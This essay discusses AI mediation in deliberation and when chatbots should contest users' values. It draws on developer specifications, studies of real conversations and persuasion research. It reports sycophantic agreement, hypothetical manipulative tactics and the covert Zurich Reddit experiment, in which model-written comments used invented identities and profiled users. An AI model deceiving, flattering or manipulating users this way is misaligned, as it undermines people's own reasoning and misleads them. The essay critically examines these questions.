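An AI mediator works with several people at once and tries to find something they can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of one, called the Habermas Machine, on 5,734 people in Britain. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

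Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked these and criticized the winner, again in private. The system then wrote revised statements, and the group voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

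Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. Revised statements were more popular than first drafts, and gave the minority's opinions slightly more weight than was proportional to its size.

To measure agreement, Tessler and colleagues subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five that divides four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five groups. In a separate experiment, people who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together, which suggests the mediation itself helped.

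The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion across the groups moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
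| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that the shifts occurred because the machine's statements favoured one side, though their test did not measure how persuasive the statements were.

### Changed values or acceptable wording

The study measured opinions about policy, not what participants valued for its own sake. Participants' own reports suggest that much of the machine's success came from its wording. They said their view had not changed after 60.3% of discussions and had moved closer to the group's after 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view, so in at least 27% of cases participants reported no change and still preferred the group's wording.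 Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even if they don't entirely agree with it.

The machine also doesn't check facts, so if a group shares a mistake, its well-written statement may repeat it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that with much larger groups, a system that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten and combining their statements in stages, which would let participants check each stage. Participants in the experiments never spoke to one another directly, which spared them social pressure but gave them little chance to build trust. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. In the deep canvassing experiments, exchanging personal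 stories seemed to matter more than arguments.

If Jane and Eric used such a mediator, both could sincerely endorse a statement that no farm should make chickens suffer when it could easily avoid doing so, and still disagree about how much effort a farmer should make to avoid it. A system that looks for the most widely acceptable statement would not need to point out this disagreement. The same system could instead describe their remaining disagreement as exactly as possible, and ask each of them whether it had described their side correctly.

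## When an AI system should contest a user's values

Suppose Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, asks a chatbot to argue her out of that view, and Eric asks it for a chicken recipe. Only Jane has asked for an argument about values, though she would say Eric needs one more than she does. Developers already have rules relevant to both requests.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. Like many professionals, Claude should by default keep its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion to itself, though it can discuss the arguments. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, so Claude should give Eric his recipe without moralizing.

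Claude should give Jane the argument she asked for. Anthropic doesn't count arguing a side at a user's request as lying, so Claude can make the case for eating meat whatever answer it would otherwise give. It may use evidence, sound reasoning, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It may not create false urgency, exploit her emotions, or use dishonest persuasion techniques against her interests, and businesses that build products on Claude cannot lift that ban. Anthropic also suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling Jane how it was influencing her, something has probably gone wrong.

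OpenAI has become more willing to let its models challenge people. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the 2024 first edition of the company's rules. A revision announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* told models not to steer users with an agenda, which leaves more room for disagreement. OpenAI introduced the current edition in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It rests on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

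*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, or help someone think again before sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A model could therefore use a guess about what Jane would think on reflection to choose what to mention, but she would still have to do the reflecting. OpenAI (2025) had already ruled out using its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that this red line hasn't changed.

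Microsoft's draft code of conduct, released in September 2026, focuses on human control over superintelligence and should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Jane's request poses no obvious problem for human control, since she starts the argument and can end it. Gradual, unrequested changes to people's values would be a problem even for a company that cared only about control, because people who could switch a system off would still have little real control if it had shaped what they wanted from it.

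The case is harder if Jane is persuaded by a poor reason. Suppose the chatbot mentions that many people find a vegetarian diet hard to keep up, and she says she is convinced. The chatbot has done what she asked, but the difficulty of giving up meat is weak evidence that eating it is right. Anthropic and OpenAI both emphasize users' own reasoning, which suggests that the chatbot should tell her that this reason is weak, even if she is then no longer convinced.

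Models don't always follow such rules. In the introduction to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 79% on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

### What happens in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a language model to classify about 300,000 conversations that called for some subjective judgement from Claude, all from one week of February 2025. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. It reframed them in another 6.6%, acknowledging a value but adding another perspective. Reframing was most common when people wanted advice about their feelings or relationships. Strong resistance tended to occur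 when they asked for unethical content or expressed moral nihilism.

These figures don't show that Claude was too agreeable. When someone who values clear writing asks for help with a cover letter, Claude has nothing to resist. A model can also resist without arguing about values, by refusing to help.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might leave people less able to think or act for themselves. They estimated how often there was severe potential for three kinds of distortion. The table illustrates each kind with a user who suspects that their partner is manipulative.

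| Kind of distortion | What the chatbot might do | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Confirm the suspicion without good evidence | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | Tell the user to put self-protection before communication | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Write a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

At the middle rate, about 480 in a million conversations would have severe potential to distort someone's value judgements. Milder cases were much more common. The chatbot in the table's second row has answered a question about what should matter to the user, often at the user's request, without arguing against anything the user believes.

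Users rated potentially distorting conversations above average. But when they seemed to have adopted a distorted value judgement or acted on the chatbot's words, their ratings fell below average, and some expressed regret. Training a model on immediate ratings would therefore reward some advice that people later wished they hadn't taken.

People rarely ask AI systems directly how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A rule that covered only such requests would miss most of the conversations in which a model could influence someone's values.

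### The case for contesting values

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that people usually treat one another as participants in a relationship, who can give and demand reasons, but can also take an "objective attitude" and see someone as a case to manage or treat. A person who takes only the objective attitude can talk to someone but cannot reason with them. By this standard, a chatbot that agreed with a user merely to keep her happy would be managing her. To take her seriously, it would have to tell her when her argument fails.

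*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a further argument from John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons to engage with an opposing view: it may be right, it may contain part of the truth, and even if it is wrong, answering it keeps one's own belief from becoming a "dead dogma". The first two matter most to a realist, but an anti-realist can also accept the third. Defending her commitment to animals could help Jane understand it better, whether or not there is a moral truth about animals.

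But respect also includes letting people choose their conversations, and Eric chose to talk about dinner. Mill's argument fits a chatbot imperfectly, too. He thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, whereas Jane's chatbot would argue the other side just as readily if she asked. But Mill also wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. A chatbot can supply such arguments to someone who knows nobody willing to argue. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that people may come to prefer arguing with chatbots to arguing with one another, because it is socially easier.

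Another argument for contesting a user's values is that doing so can correct moral errors. Imagine that a British merchant in 1750 could have consulted a chatbot about investing in a slave ship. A system that supported his values would have helped him do something terrible. But a model trained on the writing of 1750 would have picked up the prevailing opinions of the time, and it might have argued more with the few Quakers who condemned the trade than with the merchant. An AI system that argues from majority opinion will entrench the majority's errors. It would do better to argue from grounds the merchant could check for himself, such as what happened on the ships and whether he would accept the same treatment for his own children.

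Constant agreement can be harmful even when no great moral error is involved. A user may take a sycophantic chatbot's support as evidence that he is right, as Eric might after quarrelling with his sister. The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to stop agreeing automatically, which it can do without starting an argument. It can tell Eric that his sister might describe the quarrel differently and ask whether he wants to consider her side.

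### The case against

The most familiar objection is that contesting values will turn into manipulation. Philosophers have variously explained manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, tricks them into a mistake, or pressures them without forcing them. If the chatbot invents a study showing that vegetarians die young, it tricks Jane. If it politely repeats the same point until she is too tired to answer, it pressures her. It could also influence her less noticeably by using slightly childish words for vegetarians in every reply. A developer can forbid all of these tactics and still leave the chatbot many ways to argue.

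True statements that arouse emotion are harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot mentions that Jane hurts her grandmother by refusing her Sunday roast. Her grandmother's feelings matter, and Jane may have overlooked them. Anthropic's check about disclosure helps here. If the chatbot raised the point because it bears on what Jane should do, it could tell her so without weakening the argument. But telling her that it raised the point because she had sounded lonely and would be easier to persuade would probably ruin the effect. The chatbot's words could be the same in both cases, so a developer who read only the transcript might not be able to tell which reason it had.

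Unequal skill is a problem even if the chatbot is honest. It can answer anything Jane says within seconds, drawing on far more philosophy than she has read. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric theories of ancient history and finding them convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing too, and then each further reply. He concluded that someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a subject may be right to ignore both. If Jane can't answer the chatbot, this is evidence of their unequal skill, but perhaps very weak evidence about the ethics of eating meat.

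Doctors and patients are also unequal, though, and doctors address that by explaining the options in terms the patient can use, not by keeping quiet. A chatbot could likewise use its skill to find the reply that Jane couldn't think of, so that her own ability to argue no longer limits her.

A human persuader reaches a limited number of people, and other persuaders pull in other directions. OpenAI describes its models as interacting with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 60% of a population holds one moral view, and each year a chatbot persuades 2% of those who still hold it to switch, while nobody switches back. After 30 years, the share holding the original view is

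0.60 × 0.98³⁰ = 0.33, or 33%.

The majority has become a minority, even though no individual ever had more than a 2% chance of changing their mind in a given year. This assumes that the model always pushes the same way and that nobody pushes back. Kalla's experiment with hidden persuasion also suggests that chatbots have little effect on topics that users rarely raise. One advantage of scale is that researchers can run the same model through thousands of test conversations to find out which way it leans, which they could never do with millions of human persuaders.

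The loss of moral diversity would matter even if each conversation were fair. When nobody knows which basic principles are right, a society whose members live by different ones is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere, and its members can learn from one another's lives. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that the opposing views a model produces may come from a narrow range of moral outlooks and only appear pluralistic. Jane might hear arguments about animal welfare, rights and personal freedom, but never the view of a herding community in which people owe duties to the animals they eat.

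A chatbot that never contests anything doesn't fully protect diversity either. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues discuss Leuenberger's concern that an adviser built around a user's existing commitments may narrow their moral development. Leuenberger prefers a general adviser that exposes people to competing views. If someone's friends all agree, a chatbot may be their only source of unfamiliar views. The effect on diversity depends largely on whether the chatbot gives people access to many positions or moves them all toward one.

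Finally, critics can question a company's right to influence people's values. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Anthropic's constitution as the founding document of a privately governed polity, with Anthropic at the top, businesses below it and users at the bottom. Users did not vote for this arrangement. Anthropic could answer that nobody votes for newspapers, novelists or churches either, and that arguing with people is different from ruling them. This answer is incomplete, because people who buy a newspaper usually know its politics, while many people open a chatbot for practical help, such as fixing a spreadsheet, and not for its values.

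A company still has influence when its AI system stays silent on some moral questions, because choosing those questions is itself a moral judgement. Anthropic, for example, treats abortion as a topic on which Claude should be reticent, but few people would want the same reticence about slavery. The company's lack of authority over users' values is a better reason to let users see and change a model's defaults than to keep the model silent.

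### What the users of r/changemyview had agreed to

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people invite others to challenge their opinions and values, and award a mark called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on the forum. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. Several accounts claimed invented identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

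In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and told members in April 2025. The moderators objected that their rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments and that nobody had agreed to take part in research. The researchers replied that telling users would have made the test unrealistic, that a person had checked every comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems could be. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

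The users had plainly consented to having their views challenged on a forum with rules, where they expected replies from people who were telling the truth about themselves. They had not consented to being profiled by a model or to receiving replies from an invented survivor.

The invented identities also gave users false evidence. If a woman changes her mind about how courts should treat rape cases because a survivor has described going through a trial, that testimony is part of her evidence. When she learns that the survivor was invented, she loses that evidence and may not be able to tell how much of her new view depended on it. The deltas therefore count changes of mind without showing how many came from arguments that would still persuade users who knew the identities were invented. The researchers could have asked users to consent to receiving AI-written arguments at some unspecified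 time over several months. That would have made the test slightly less realistic but let users refuse.

### Conditions for a legitimate argument

The main reason to require an invitation is respect for the user's autonomy. The studies of AI persuasion did not compare invited moral arguments with uninvited ones, so support for this requirement comes from reasoning rather than experiments. The Reddit case also shows that an invitation has limits. Jane has asked for arguments about meat, but she hasn't asked the chatbot to question her religion, even if her religion is why she gave up meat. If the chatbot thinks her religion is relevant, it can ask before questioning it. She can also withdraw the invitation.

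An AI system should sometimes contest a user's values without being asked. If a father tells a chatbot that family honour requires him to lock up his daughter, the chatbot should object at once because someone else would suffer. It can refuse to help and explain why, even if he isn't persuaded or won't discuss the matter.

Besides disclosing that it is an AI, the chatbot should tell Jane which conclusion it is arguing for and whether she, its developer or some other business chose that conclusion. People may not work this out for themselves. In Teng's experiment, participants rated a covertly persuasive chatbot much like a neutral one. The evidence that disclosure improves people's judgment is weaker. In one experiment, a label naming an AI as the author made no difference, and in another, a warning about political bias made people resist accurate corrections. The case for disclosure is therefore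 mainly moral. Jane is entitled to know how someone is trying to change her views, even if knowing doesn't help her evaluate the arguments.

Requiring accuracy has the best experimental support. In the conspiracy conversations, an instruction to be accurate weakened arguments for the theories far more than arguments against them. This supports checking the factual premises of a moral argument, but checking them doesn't help when Jane and the chatbot agree on the facts and weigh them differently.

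The evidence for presenting the strongest opposing case is indirect. Judges usually did better on factual questions after hearing a debate than after hearing one adviser, and people who had prepared reasons for equality were harder to talk out of valuing it. Neither result shows that hearing both sides improves judgements about basic values. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built a prototype, CONSIDER, that would allow a more direct test. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary that the user corrects. A second uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees, including commitments that this person would not give up. A third argues from that profile and tries to separate disputes about facts from conflicts between values.

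Because the profile exists before the argument starts, the opponent is less likely to drift toward the user's way of putting things. The summary is a weak point, since people who repeatedly let an AI put their values into words may begin to adopt its words. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say the confirmation step is only a partial check on this. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify other risks, including that people might treat the exchange as a contest or become more entrenched. No controlled trial has yet tested whether the prototype helps users understand their own values or their opponents'.

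Jane might object that she asked for one side only. The chatbot can respect that during the argument and offer the best vegetarian reply at the end. If she declines it, she at least does so knowing that a reply exists.

Giving users time to reconsider may do little by itself. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to wait and think, but the order of cases still affected their judgments. The effects of moral conversations with chatbots were also still measurable two weeks later. Delay is easier to justify when someone is about to act on an opinion. American consumer law gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers, partly because buyers may agree under pressure and regret it. *Who's in Charge?* also reports signs of regret, which support a delay before acting. If a conversation persuades someone to break off contact with a parent, the chatbot could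 suggest sleeping on the decision before it drafts the message. Researchers have not yet tested whether this reduces regret.

The last condition is to treat facts, inconsistencies and basic values differently. A chatbot can simply correct a relevant factual error, because the user can check the correction and the developer can test the chatbot. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If Eric asks for a chicken recipe because he believes that nobody can stay healthy without meat, the chatbot can give him the recipe and tell him in a sentence that the belief is wrong. It doesn't need to say whether he should eat chicken.

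A chatbot should take more care when a user's views are inconsistent. The surgeon experiment showed that one conflicting case can make people revise a principle, so a chatbot that points out the conflict between Eric's views on dogfighting and chicken should mention every reasonable way to resolve it. If the disagreement is about a basic value, the chatbot should normally wait until the user invites a challenge, give the considerations on both sides, and tell the user when the only remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give them. This part of the rule has no direct experimental support. It also requires the chatbot to recognize which values are basic, and people often can't do that even for their own values.

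The rule also allows bias, because a chatbot could correct facts and point out inconsistencies only when this favours one side. Researchers can test for this bias by giving a model matched conversations in which Jane and Eric make equally serious mistakes, and counting how often it corrects each.
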